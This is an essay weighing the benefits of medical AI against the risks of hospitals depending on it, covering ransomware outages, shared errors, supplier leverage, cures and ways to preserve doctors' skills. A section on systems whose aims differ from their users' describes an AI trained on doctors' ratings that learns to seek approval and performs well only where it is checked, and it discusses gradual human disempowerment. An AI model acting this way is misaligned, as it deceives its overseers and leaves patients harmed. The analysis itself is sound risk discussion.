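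In the first week of a ransomware attack, hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients than usual, and they took two to three weeks to recover. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The earlier working paper estimated about one extra death per hundred such patients. It found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died may have been close to death anyway.

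The attack left the doctors without records, scans and, in one Vermont hospital, the equipment that delivers chemotherapy. They still had their understanding of medicine, which could not replace these but let them examine patients, work out which tests they could do without and decide who could not wait. If they had needed the computers for that as well, the attack would probably have done more harm.

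Younger doctors may already find it harder to work without computers. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey by Zhao and colleagues of surgical residents at a trauma centre after an attack. Residents who were good with digital systems had trouble adapting to manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them. The residents struggled with procedures, not diagnosis, but the hospital still needed people who could work without the computers.

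In a short outage, the substitutes for understanding would work fairly well. Protocols cover the common emergencies, and a pharmacy's existing stock could keep the invented lung treatment going for weeks. But stock can become unusable if the records for it are lost. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a hospital in Dax, France, that cancelled operations because it had lost the digital records it needed to verify that its instruments were sterile.

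A second AI system would help if it didn't depend on the same computers. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that when criminals attacked the university's health system in October 2026, staff were told to unplug every desktop and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi. A chatbot on the hospital network would have been useless. Doctors could still have used one on their phones over the mobile network, but without the patients' records. The people worst off would be those whose cases no protocol covers, such as the one lung patient in ten whose drugs had stopped working.

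### How often the tool can be missing

A tool that sometimes fails may still be worth depending on. Suppose doctors find a growth in a share *b* of their patients before they have AI, *a* when they use it, and *d* when they have grown used to it and must work without it. If AI is missing in a share *m* of cases, they find growths in (1 − *m*)*a* + *md* of patients on average. This equals what they found before AI when

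*m* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *d*)

The Polish colonoscopy study gives 28.4% for *b* and 22.4% for *d*. If *a* is 34%, to illustrate, doctors would find growths in 56 more patients per thousand examined with AI than they used to, and in 60 fewer per thousand examined without it. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so AI would have to be unavailable in almost half of all cases (48%) before patients were worse off on average. The table shows how this changes with other figures, keeping *b* at 28.4%.

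| Found with AI (*a*) | Found without it, after habituation (*d*) | Share of cases without AI at which gain and loss balance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.4% | 21% |
| 34% | 22.4% | 48% |
| 36.5% | 22.4% | 57% |
| 34% | 10% | 23% |
| 34% | 0% | 16% |

The 36.5% is the Polish starting rate plus the 8.1-point benefit from the pooled trials. In the last row, doctors can find nothing without AI, yet AI would still have to be unavailable in about a sixth of cases for dependence to be a net loss. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack on a hospital at more than 24 days. A hospital that had one such attack a year would be without its computers about 7% of the time, so dependence is easy to justify on these figures.

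The figures may overstate AI's benefit. With AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, and if that is the right value for *a*, dependence does harm from the start. The figures may also overstate AI's harm, because the value for *d* assumes that AI caused the entire fall in unaided detection, which the study could not establish.

A more serious problem is that an average doesn't reflect when the failures happen. If fifty hospitals each lose their AI system for a different week of the year, a hospital in trouble can send urgent patients to its neighbours or telephone a colleague whose system is working. If they all lose it in the same week, it can do neither. AI is unavailable about 2% of the time in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near an attacked hospital took in nearly all of the emergency patients it could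 not treat, with no sign of more deaths among their own patients. The attacks would probably have killed more people if those neighbours had been down too.

One faulty product can disrupt many hospitals at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a software update that crashed computers. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet connections of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 of them. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were used directly in patient care, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing medical images. They found that 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, while 8% were down for more than two days. Their method detects lost connections, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

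Even a brief failure on this scale leaves a backlog. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit many English hospitals at once, though somebody found a way to switch it off the same day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that admissions fell by 6% at the infected hospitals, which also cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments.

The formula also treats one week without AI every year much like one year without it every fifty years. Most colonoscopies can wait a week, but over a year some of the growths that doctors missed would become harder to treat. The Norwegian trial suggests that doctors might be finding as many growths as ever well before the year ended. A specialty whose members had never learned to work without AI would recover more slowly.

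### When every hospital gets the same wrong answer

Suppose the AI system tells every doctor to double the dose when the lung drugs stop working, and the larger dose slowly damages the heart. Severe scarring of the lungs strains the heart anyway, so each doctor sees one or two deaths that seem to be caused by the disease.

Mistakes are easier to find when doctors disagree. If half the country's hospitals doubled the dose and the other half added a third drug, somebody could compare the results. That comparison is impossible when every hospital follows the same advice. Human professions have also made uniform mistakes, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy. But a few surgeons always doubted that operation, and doubters eventually helped organise the trials that discredited it.

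Someone who understood the lung drugs might have asked what a double dose would do outside the lungs and suggested scanning a few patients' hearts. A trial could have found the damage without anyone understanding it, but only if the organisers had thought to test the higher dose and record how well the patients' hearts worked.

A second AI system is useful here to the extent that its errors differ from the first system's. If two systems each give wrong advice in 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But two systems that learned from the same papers may well share mistakes. If the second system repeats four-fifths of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and a doctor who takes their agreement as confirmation is hardly safer than before. (Air France 447 carried more than one airspeed probe, but ice probably blocked them at almost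 the same time.) Hospitals could measure the overlap by giving both systems cases with known answers, but nobody yet knows the answers for patients who have stopped responding to the lung drugs.

Old protocols would help more than old drug stocks, which would only let a doctor keep giving too high a dose. If she looked up the original protocol, she would at least see that the dose had doubled and might ask why, unless the hospital had also let the AI system update its protocols.

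### When the owner restricts the system or raises its price

The figures for *a*, *b* and *d* also show how dependence strengthens a supplier. A hospital that is new to AI finds growths in 5.6 more patients per hundred when it buys the system. Once its doctors rely on the system, giving it up would mean missing growths in 11.6 more patients per hundred. The system has not improved, but the hospital now has about twice as much to lose, so a supplier without competitors can charge more. If the doctors could still find growths in 28.4% of patients without help, the hospital would avoid much of that price increase.

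A rival AI system would usually protect hospitals better than their doctors' understanding could. If another company sells a system that is nearly as good, the first can charge extra only for what its own does better. This protection disappears if both companies rent their computers from a third company that cuts them off, or if a government forbids both to serve a country.

No AI company could take away the two lung drugs, because they are old, and doctors could keep following the last protocol they had. Existing treatments would therefore be fairly safe for a while. But the company could withhold new advice, which matters most to patients whose treatment has failed. If its AI had also designed the drug, the company might control the patent, and a stockpile would only delay the problem.

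Knowledge alone does not free people from a supplier either. In 2015, Turing Pharmaceuticals bought the US rights to Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, and raised the price from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. Chemists had known how to make it for about sixty years, but American regulators did not approve a generic version until 2020. Making the drug required a factory and a licence as well as the recipe. Replacing an AI system's medical advice would likewise take laboratories, money and people who knew enough to use them.

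### When the system's aims differ from its users'

An AI system may also pursue something other than patients' health. Its owner might have done this deliberately, for example by making it favour a sponsor's drugs, or it might be an accident of training. If developers reward a system for answers that doctors rate highly, it may learn to give answers that doctors like, whether or not they help patients. Such a goal is harder to detect than a mistaken dose, because a system that seeks approval will tend to do well wherever people check its work. Good results on the cases they check would then reveal little about the rest.

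Eric Horvitz and Robert West raised a similar concern in a June 2026 editorial in *Science*. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) recounts their argument that AI systems may learn the fears and needs behind people's preferences, and that systems designed to win approval could gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism. They think the period in which people can keep AI intelligible is getting shorter. Without a sustained effort, they write, people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

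Their warning is about understanding AI systems, but knowledge of medicine may be more useful for catching a system with the wrong aims. A doctor who knows the alternative treatments can notice that a system never suggests the cheap one, without examining its inner workings. Pettersen proposes that people should be able to ask what a system is designed to optimise, what it cannot determine and who is responsible if its advice does harm. This standard doesn't require anybody to follow every calculation.

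A second AI system could search millions of recommendations for a bias that no individual doctor would see. But it would have to be free of the same bias, and somebody would have to judge whether the pattern it found was a fault or good medicine. Protocols from before the first system arrived would provide a basis for comparison. Stockpiled drugs would be little use, since nobody would know there was a reason to use them.

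### Understanding and influence

People could also lose control of medicine without any AI system having aims of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human work and thought, which people can withhold by striking or refusing orders. As AI takes over their work, institutions have less need for people's support and may drift away from what people want. Nobody has to plan this, because each company or state hands a little more work to AI to avoid falling behind its competitors.

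The argument also applies to hospitals, although Kulveit and colleagues mention medicine only in passing. An insurer that wants to deny patients an expensive treatment now faces doctors who object. If AI systems made the decisions, there might be nobody able to object. Even then, patients could be healthier than ever. In the milder of their scenarios, people live well but have less and less say. In the harsher one, they resemble cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

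Understanding and influence don't always go together. Voters influence drug regulation without knowing pharmacology, and a doctor who fully understands a treatment has no influence if her hospital forbids her to overrule the AI system. Still, influence is hard to use without understanding, because people have to know what to demand. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on more AI. A patients' group that wanted to challenge a hospital's AI system could face the same difficulty.

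One proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is to require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate fields such as law and science on their own. The paper also warns that limiting AI's influence often means giving up something valuable, which gives people a reason to evade the limits.

Kulveit and colleagues reason through the process but do not measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Medicine may also drift less easily than other fields, because people notice when they are ill and governments publish death rates. But those figures would not reveal a treatment that nobody had looked for or that a hospital had quietly stopped offering.

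### Whether AI could teach people again

If doctors lose medical knowledge gradually and the AI system still works, the loss need not be permanent, because a system that knows medicine can also teach it. If a hospital discovered that its doctors could no longer diagnose without help, the system could write practice cases for them, answer questions at any hour and explain what biologists know about every drug. The doctors might learn much faster this way than from old textbooks.

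Having an AI teach people medicine is a poor answer when that AI is the system that has failed. Nobody can take lessons from it during an outage. If its advice about doses is wrong, its lessons will probably be wrong too, and trainees will learn the mistake. An owner who restricts medical advice can also restrict teaching, and a system with other aims could leave out whatever would help people detect them. A separate AI system would avoid most of these problems if people had reason to trust it. A hospital with access to several independent systems might therefore be far from helpless even if its doctors knew little.

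Better teaching would not remove the delay either. Surgeons have to practise on real patients, and better teaching would not make suitable cases arrive more often. Even if AI halved a ten-year training, a specialty that had lost all its experts would have no new ones for five years.

A teacher also cannot restore knowledge that nobody ever had. To help with the lung drugs, the AI system would have to supply a new explanation, and biologists would have to test it. If they had forgotten too much biology to do that, they would have to relearn it first, perhaps from the system whose explanation they needed to test.

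## The case that curing disease matters more

People who would accept the dangers of dependence point to the deaths that better treatments might prevent. The World Health Organization estimates that noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, killed at least 43 million people in 2021. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels accounted for at least 19 million of those deaths, cancers for 10 million (about 27,000 a day) and chronic lung diseases for 4 million. About 18 million of the people who died were under 70.

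New treatments could not prevent all of these deaths. Someone who survives cancer will eventually die of something else, and many people die because they never get a treatment that already exists. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet the WHO estimates that it killed 1.23 million people in 2024. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) cites figures showing that modern drugs cure 95% of the people who take them for hepatitis C, but that two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. Still, doctors have no comparable treatment for most people with Alzheimer's disease or a cancer that has spread, and the hope for AI is largely that it will help patients like these.

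### Amodei's forecast

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of many AI systems, would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expected the results to include ways to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

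Amodei claims that major discoveries, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are new tools for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he infers that talent is scarcer than luck or money. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer scientists might have realised this sooner. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if AI systems did everything biologists do, including planning experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out.

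He did not expect a century's progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and animal experiments can last months. He was more hopeful about human trials. He argued that many are slow because researchers need huge numbers of patients to measure the effect of drugs that barely work, and that a drug that works very well can get through faster.

By August 2026 Amodei thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had yet to deliver the benefits they had promised the world. Willison (2026) reproduces part of a post on X in which Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei also saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine.

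Three months later, in a video for potential investors in Anthropic, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. In August, Amodei had objected to advertising cures before delivering them, not to expecting them. His two statements are therefore consistent, although a video for investors is also a kind of advertising.

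### What AI had delivered by late 2026

A few days after the August post, the drug companies Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised vaccine had reduced the risk that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would return after surgery. Reuters' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) describes this as the first success in a late-stage trial for a cancer vaccine made from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins.

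To make each vaccine, researchers compare DNA from the patient's tumour with DNA from healthy tissue and look for mutations that only the tumour has. These mutations can give cancer cells abnormal protein fragments, which the immune system may learn to recognise. Software that uses machine learning ranks the fragments, and the makers encode up to 34 of them in a strand of mRNA. The patient's cells then produce the fragments, which train the immune system to attack the tumour's cells.

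The trial enrolled 1,137 people after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma. Everyone received Keytruda, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, and the rest received a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) gives the full results, which the companies released in October. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive with no sign of the cancer returning, compared with 70.0% of the others. The vaccine therefore prevented recurrence or death in about 12 of every 100 patients during that time. Serious side effects were about equally common in the two groups. Researchers do not yet know whether vaccinated patients live longer.

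The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from machine learning because, as Ji points out, nobody in it received a vaccine with targets chosen by another method. It compared the whole vaccine with no vaccine, so it tested the software, the mRNA and the idea of training the immune system all at once. A third group, given vaccines with targets chosen by a simpler method, could have shown what the algorithm added.

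The trial also gives a reason to doubt that effective drugs can always be tested quickly. The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses, and the benefit appeared only afterwards. A better vaccine might have shown a larger difference, but researchers would still have had to wait for cancers to return in the comparison group.

AI played a larger part in rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for scarred lungs, because it chose both the target and the molecule. The company's earlier randomised trial lasted 12 weeks and had only 71 patients, 16 of whom did not finish. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in the final-stage trial. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will receive the drug or a placebo for a year, and the trial will measure how fast their lungs lose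 capacity.

Another drug is further along, if it counts as AI-designed. Chemists designed zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis, using software that simulates the physics of how molecules attach to a target, with some help from machine learning. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it beat a rival drug that acts on the same target. American regulators should decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

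General-purpose AI systems have also begun to do some of this work. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, its model Claude spent one to two days at a time designing proteins to attach to particular targets. An outside laboratory made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Ji reports that 354 attached as intended, including at least one for each of 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug, since the protein may never reach the diseased cells or may do harm elsewhere.

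The clearest benefit to patients may come from detecting cancer earlier. Demsas cites a breast-screening trial, known as MASAI, in which AI contributed to a 12% reduction in cancers that came to light between scheduled screenings. About 99% of people whose breast cancer is found before it spreads survive for five years, against roughly a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs. (Part of that gap arises simply because an early diagnosis starts the five years sooner.)

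None of this comes close to a century of progress, but that does not refute Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years begin only once AI systems can do everything a biologist does.

### Patients who cannot wait

The melanoma trial shows how much harm a delay would do. In the group without the vaccine, three in ten patients relapsed or died within two years. If regulators had refused to approve the vaccine until someone could explain why the software ranked one fragment above another, about twelve of every hundred new patients would have relapsed or died within two years when the vaccine could have prevented it. The explanation might not have changed how anyone used the vaccine.

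But medicine already makes patients wait. People with scarred lungs who receive the placebo in the rentosertib trial will go a year without a drug that may work. Most doctors accept this because trials often reveal that a promising drug is useless or dangerous. Ji cites a review which found that 40% to 50% of failures in human testing happen because the drug does not work well enough, and about 30% because it is too toxic. A trial also has a planned end, whereas the search for a mechanism may go on for decades, as it has for metformin. A rule that patients must wait for an explanation could therefore mean that they never get the drug.

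The risk of taking an unexplained drug also depends on how ill the patient is. Someone with a few months to live has little to fear from a side effect that appears after ten years. Many of the melanoma patients had more to lose, since surgery had already removed their tumours and 70% of those who got only Keytruda remained free of cancer for two years. A healthy person who takes a preventive drug for thirty years has the most reason to ask how it works. The urgency of illness is therefore a strong argument for giving unexplained drugs to the dying, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody.

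### Patients who never understood their treatment

Hardly any of the patients who received the vaccine could have named the mutations in their tumours or said what the 34 fragments were, and they were no worse off for it. If patients have always accepted treatments they could not explain, it may seem odd to object when their doctors do the same with AI. London makes a similar point about doctors in defending accurate but unexplained systems.

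But a patient's ignorance is fairly safe partly because somebody else knows more, as in Hardwig's chain of trust. If a vaccinated patient develops a strange rash, her doctor knows that the vaccine stimulates the immune system and can ask an immunologist about the rash. If the treatment were unexplained, the doctor would have nobody better informed to ask.

An unexplained AI treatment can still be good, but people should compare it with drugs whose mechanism nobody knew, such as early aspirin, rather than with tablets that a patient has never read about. Aspirin has a good record, but doctors had decades of experience with it and no reason to fear losing access to it.

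### Explaining a treatment after people start using it

If doctors start using the invented lung drugs at once, biologists can still spend the next twenty years working out how the drugs work. They may even learn faster, because thousands of treated patients will provide blood samples and scans, and those who don't respond will offer clues too. Researchers learned much of what they know about paracetamol and metformin after patients had been taking the drugs for years.

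This can happen only if somebody pays for the research and people know enough biology to carry it out. Neither is certain. Zittrain worries that companies may be content with answers that sell. Researchers who leave the explaining to AI also risk losing the ability to do it themselves.

Regulators can deal with much of this without delaying the treatment. They could approve the lung drugs on condition that the makers pay for research into how the drugs work, store samples from patients who stop responding, and share those samples with outside laboratories. Regulators already make some approvals conditional, usually on further trials. These conditions would not guarantee an explanation, but patients who would otherwise die could take the drugs while researchers looked for one.

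### Whether healthier people learn more

Disease also limits what people learn and discover. A biologist who dies of cancer at 50 could have done another fifteen years of research and teaching, and a student who nurses a sick parent may never finish her training. Children learn less when they are ill. The economist Hoyt Bleakley studied a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite, in the American South from about 1910. School attendance and literacy rose most in the areas where the infection had been most common. Cures could therefore increase people's understanding of the world, even if AI supplied them.

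Bleakley's result supports the view that curing disease leaves people better educated, but it gives little reason to think that they would keep the medical knowledge they would need if the AI failed. Children who no longer have hookworm learn to read, which doesn't by itself enable them to explain why a lung drug fails. Healthier people will have more time and energy for study, but they may use it to study law or music, and they may have less reason to study medicine if AI appears to have solved it.

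### What it would cost to wait

Suppose a therapy that nobody can explain would save one million lives a year. If regulators hold it back for three years while biologists look for its mechanism, three million people die who could have lived. The wait might still be worth it if it made a much larger disaster less likely. For a disaster that would kill one billion people, the benefit of waiting equals the cost when the wait cuts the chance of disaster by three million divided by one billion, or 0.3 percentage points. In general,

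cut needed = (lives saved per year × years of waiting) / deaths in the disaster

The table shows how the answer changes with other guesses.

| Lives saved per year | Years of waiting | Deaths in the disaster | Cut needed in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 1 billion | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 billion | 1 point |
| 1 million | 3 | 100 million | 3 points |
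| 1 million | 3 | 10 million | 30 points |
| 10 million | 3 | 1 billion | 3 points |

A billion deaths is about sixteen years of deaths from all causes worldwide at the current rate. A single drug is very unlikely to do that much harm, because it harms mainly the people who take it. A disaster on this scale would have to come from dependence on AI across most of medicine, for example through a shared error or the loss of the AI system. The calculation therefore applies better to a rule for all AI treatments than to a decision about one. Such a rule would delay many treatments at once, so the harm from delay might be closer to the last row of the table.

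Suppose one person thinks that relying on unexplained treatments carries a 2% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, and that waiting would halve that chance. Waiting would then save ten million lives on average, more than three times the three million lost to the delay in the first row. Another person puts the chance at 0.2% and thinks waiting would reduce it by a tenth. By her estimate, waiting would save 200,000 lives on average and lose three million. The two agree about the value of a life and how well the therapy works, but reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait.

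Nobody can settle their disagreement by observation. A trial can estimate how many lives a therapy saves, but no one has a record of civilisations that depended on AI for their medicine. A researcher would need to watch nearly 15,000 civilisations that waited, and as many that did not, to detect a fall in the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7% at the usual statistical standards. People can study smaller failures, such as hospital outages, but these do not show how often a very large one would happen.

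Changing some of the hidden assumptions favours waiting. Counting lives treats a patient who gains ten years the same as a disaster victim who loses forty. Counting years of life instead lowers the cut needed in the first row from 0.3 to 0.075 percentage points. If the disaster killed all eight billion people alive, the cut needed would be less than 0.04 points, even before counting the people who would never be born.

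The case for using the therapy at once is stronger under other assumptions. Biologists may not find the mechanism in three years. If they have only a one-in-five chance, finding it would have to cut the risk of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, not 0.3, to justify the same wait. The calculation also counts everything biologists learn during the wait as a benefit of waiting, although they could learn most of it while patients were taking the drug. Suppose three years of research would cut the risk by 0.4 points if doctors waited and by 0.35 points if they did not. Waiting would then reduce the risk by only an extra 0.05 points, which would save 500,000 lives on average, while three million people would die because of the delay.

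People who want to delay a tested treatment because understanding protects against disaster also have to show that using the treatment would prevent people from gaining that understanding. This could happen if funders lost interest or biologists stopped learning the subject, but protecting the research and training would be a better first response than withholding the drug.

### Whether people have to choose

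The calculation assumes that cures come first and understanding later, if at all. Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, argued in 2026 that finding the mechanisms of disease is the bottleneck in making new drugs. If she is right, an AI system that designed molecules a thousand times faster would mostly produce molecules aimed at the wrong targets. A high share of drugs fail because they do not work, which fits her view, since a drug can hit its target perfectly and still not help the patient if the target does not cause the disease.

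On this view, people who want cures should fund much of the same research as people who want understanding. The leading examples so far support this view. The melanoma vaccine's makers know how it is supposed to train the immune system, and Insilico's biologists know which protein rentosertib blocks. Amodei's essay also fits Koller's argument better than his later promises suggest, because the discoveries he expected to speed up medicine were tools that increase people's "understanding and control" of living things.

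Koller's argument does not remove the conflict entirely, because AI may still find some useful drugs before anyone knows how they work, or find a mechanism in a form that no person can understand.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that better data matter more than smarter AI. For example, hospitals hold enormous numbers of cancer scans and records, but Ji explains that the useful sample shrinks quickly once researchers divide patients by type of cancer, mutation, age, previous treatment and other illnesses. The rare combinations, where a doctor most needs advice about an individual, may include only a handful of people, and a more capable AI system cannot recover measurements that nobody took.

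Amodei anticipated this objection and replied that AI could invent new ways to measure things and run the experiments, as well as analyse existing data. The history of CRISPR supports him, since biologists had an important clue for decades before anyone saw how to use it. It offers less support when it comes to treatments for particular patients, because researchers often lack such a clue. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who debated the question with Demsas, expects AI to change the world greatly but doubts that it will do as much for cancer. She argues that AI systems are good at tasks with answers that somebody can check, and that curing cancer involves many tasks that lack such answers.

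If Javorsky is right, the world can speed up cures by taking better measurements of more patients, and would gain less than Amodei expects from making AI systems more powerful. Better data would also help human biologists, so societies would face less pressure to accept discoveries they cannot understand in order to get cures. If Amodei is right, smarter systems will produce many of the missing measurements themselves, and a country that held those systems back would lose treatments. The evidence so far does not show which of them is right, because the melanoma vaccine needed both good data from each tumour and software to rank the findings.

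### Understanding for its own sake

The discussion so far has treated understanding as valuable only for what it helps people do. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, thinks this leaves out something important. *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* (Shah, 2026) argues that people who talk about accelerating science confuse its products, such as papers and drugs, with the activity of doing it. Shah fears a future with "discoveries but not discoverers". A graduate student who struggles with a failed experiment or argues over ambiguous data learns to think differently, and in his view this change is part of what makes science valuable.

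Shah wants scientists to use AI as an instrument while they continue to choose the questions, judge the results and take responsibility for them. Much of his case is practical, and some of it goes further than the evidence. He writes that people consistently become less capable as a tool does more for them, but the longer colonoscopy studies found no clear loss. He also claims that science without human practice would be "impoverished in ways that matter more than any efficiency gain could compensate", which better evidence on skills could not refute.

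The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has offered a reason why understanding might be valuable in itself. In one of his examples, a father knows that faulty wiring burned down the family's house, and tells his young son. The boy now knows the cause from trusting his father, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. To understand, he would have to fit the facts together himself. Pritchard therefore counts understanding as an achievement, a success due to a person's own ability, and he thinks achievements are worth having for their own sake. A doctor who learns from an AI system that the lung drugs work is in the boy's position.

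Given two worlds with the same cures and equally safe patients, most people would probably prefer the one in which somebody understood the cures. The Fields medallists' complaint about AI in mathematics depends on a similar preference. But some achievements, such as memorising a telephone directory, are trivial, so Pritchard's argument alone does not show how valuable it is to understand a disease.

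It also does not show that understanding is worth more than patients' lives. Shah's word "efficiency" fits the money saved when an AI system writes a paper for a few dollars, but it obscures the lives saved when one finds a cure five years early. Few scientists would tell a father with melanoma that he must go without a working vaccine so that a student could have the experience of discovering it. The student could still have other experiences, but if the father died he would lose all of his future ones, including the chance to understand anything.

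Understanding also keeps the value Pritchard describes if the cure comes first. Chess players still enjoy working out why a move is good when a computer found it, and a biologist who explained the lung drugs ten years after their approval would understand them just as well as if she had invented them. She would miss only the distinction of being first. The intrinsic value of understanding is therefore a good reason to give people the time, money and training to study cures that AI has found, but not to keep those cures from patients.

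## Ways to keep human capacity while using AI

According to Tanner, Eric Poon told the New York conference that part of his job is to work out "what are the skills that we need to retain". Hospitals cannot keep their doctors in practice at everything, and losing some skills does little harm. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the San Francisco physician Robert Wachter says that he can no longer read a map and that this is fine.

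An ability is most worth keeping if people would need it sooner than they could relearn it. Every hospital needs somebody who can treat a patient in shock without AI, because the patient would die before anyone could look up how. Finding out why the invented lung drugs have stopped working would take months in any case, so a country could manage with a few teams who know how to investigate. Doctors also need the knowledge to notice when an AI system is wrong in their everyday work.

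### Working without AI on purpose

The most direct proposal is for doctors to do some of their work without AI. This is meant to keep unused abilities from decaying, which is the second step of the argument. Ang (2025) reported in The Straits Times that two of Singapore's public hospital groups had introduced "AI-free periods" for doctors by October 2025. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, proposes AI-withdrawal exercises for trainees and a minimum standard of unaided work, modelled on aviation. Verdonk, who works at a French military research institute, thinks this matters most for doctors in wars, disasters and remote clinics, who may have no AI when stress makes it hardest to think.

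The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether AI-free days are enough to preserve doctors' unaided skill. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they had AI-free days throughout, while the rate among the Japanese doctors, who also worked regularly without AI, did not fall. A trial that randomly assigned doctors different amounts of AI-free work would be more informative than either study.

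This kind of practice also prepares doctors for only part of an outage. On 13 October 2026, a missed security update disrupted all three of Singapore's public hospital groups, including the two with AI-free periods, for nine and a half hours. According to The Straits Times' *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore’s hospitals* (2026), the outage affected drug dispensing, bookings and billing, and about 4,000 appointments had to be rescheduled. Being able to diagnose without AI doesn't help doctors get drugs from a pharmacy whose computers are down. The article argues that hospitals that rely more on clinical AI will need backup systems as well as manual procedures.

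### What hospitals ask of their trainees

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported on 29 October that American hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Two written policies for trainees show what such safeguards can look like.

Oregon Health & Science University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026) lets each training programme bar residents from an AI tool until they reach set milestones, a rule aimed at preventing never-skilling. Residents must also learn to work with and without AI, and must tell their supervisors when a list of possible diagnoses came from an AI system. UnityPoint Health's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence in GME*, approved in Iowa in June 2025, lets each programme decide whether, when and how trainees use chatbots and AI note-takers, and requires programmes to report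 on the effects every year.

These rules require few resources, but neither policy requires a test taken without AI, so a programme could follow all of them and still produce doctors who can't reason without a chatbot. The rules are also hard to enforce when every resident has a phone.

To catch skill loss early, a hospital needs to know the warning signs. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) report on a year-long study of 42 people at a hospital system where an AI tool drafted radiation plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster and staff grew more confident. After a few months, some began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers added a display of who had changed a plan, when and why, and kept those records from management so that people would be honest. They also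 proposed a set of early-warning signs, steps to contain skill loss and routines for recovering from it. The study used interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud, so it is better evidence of what staff feared than of skills they had lost. Still, staff may notice problems that faster planning would hide, such as a doctor approving every plan.

### Answering before the AI does

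Doctors can also keep reasoning while they use AI by writing down their own answer before they look at the system's. The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus puts it this way in the AAMC article: "Do the work first, consult AI second." Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia, has written similar guidance for students. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes makes a class solve problems with laptops closed.

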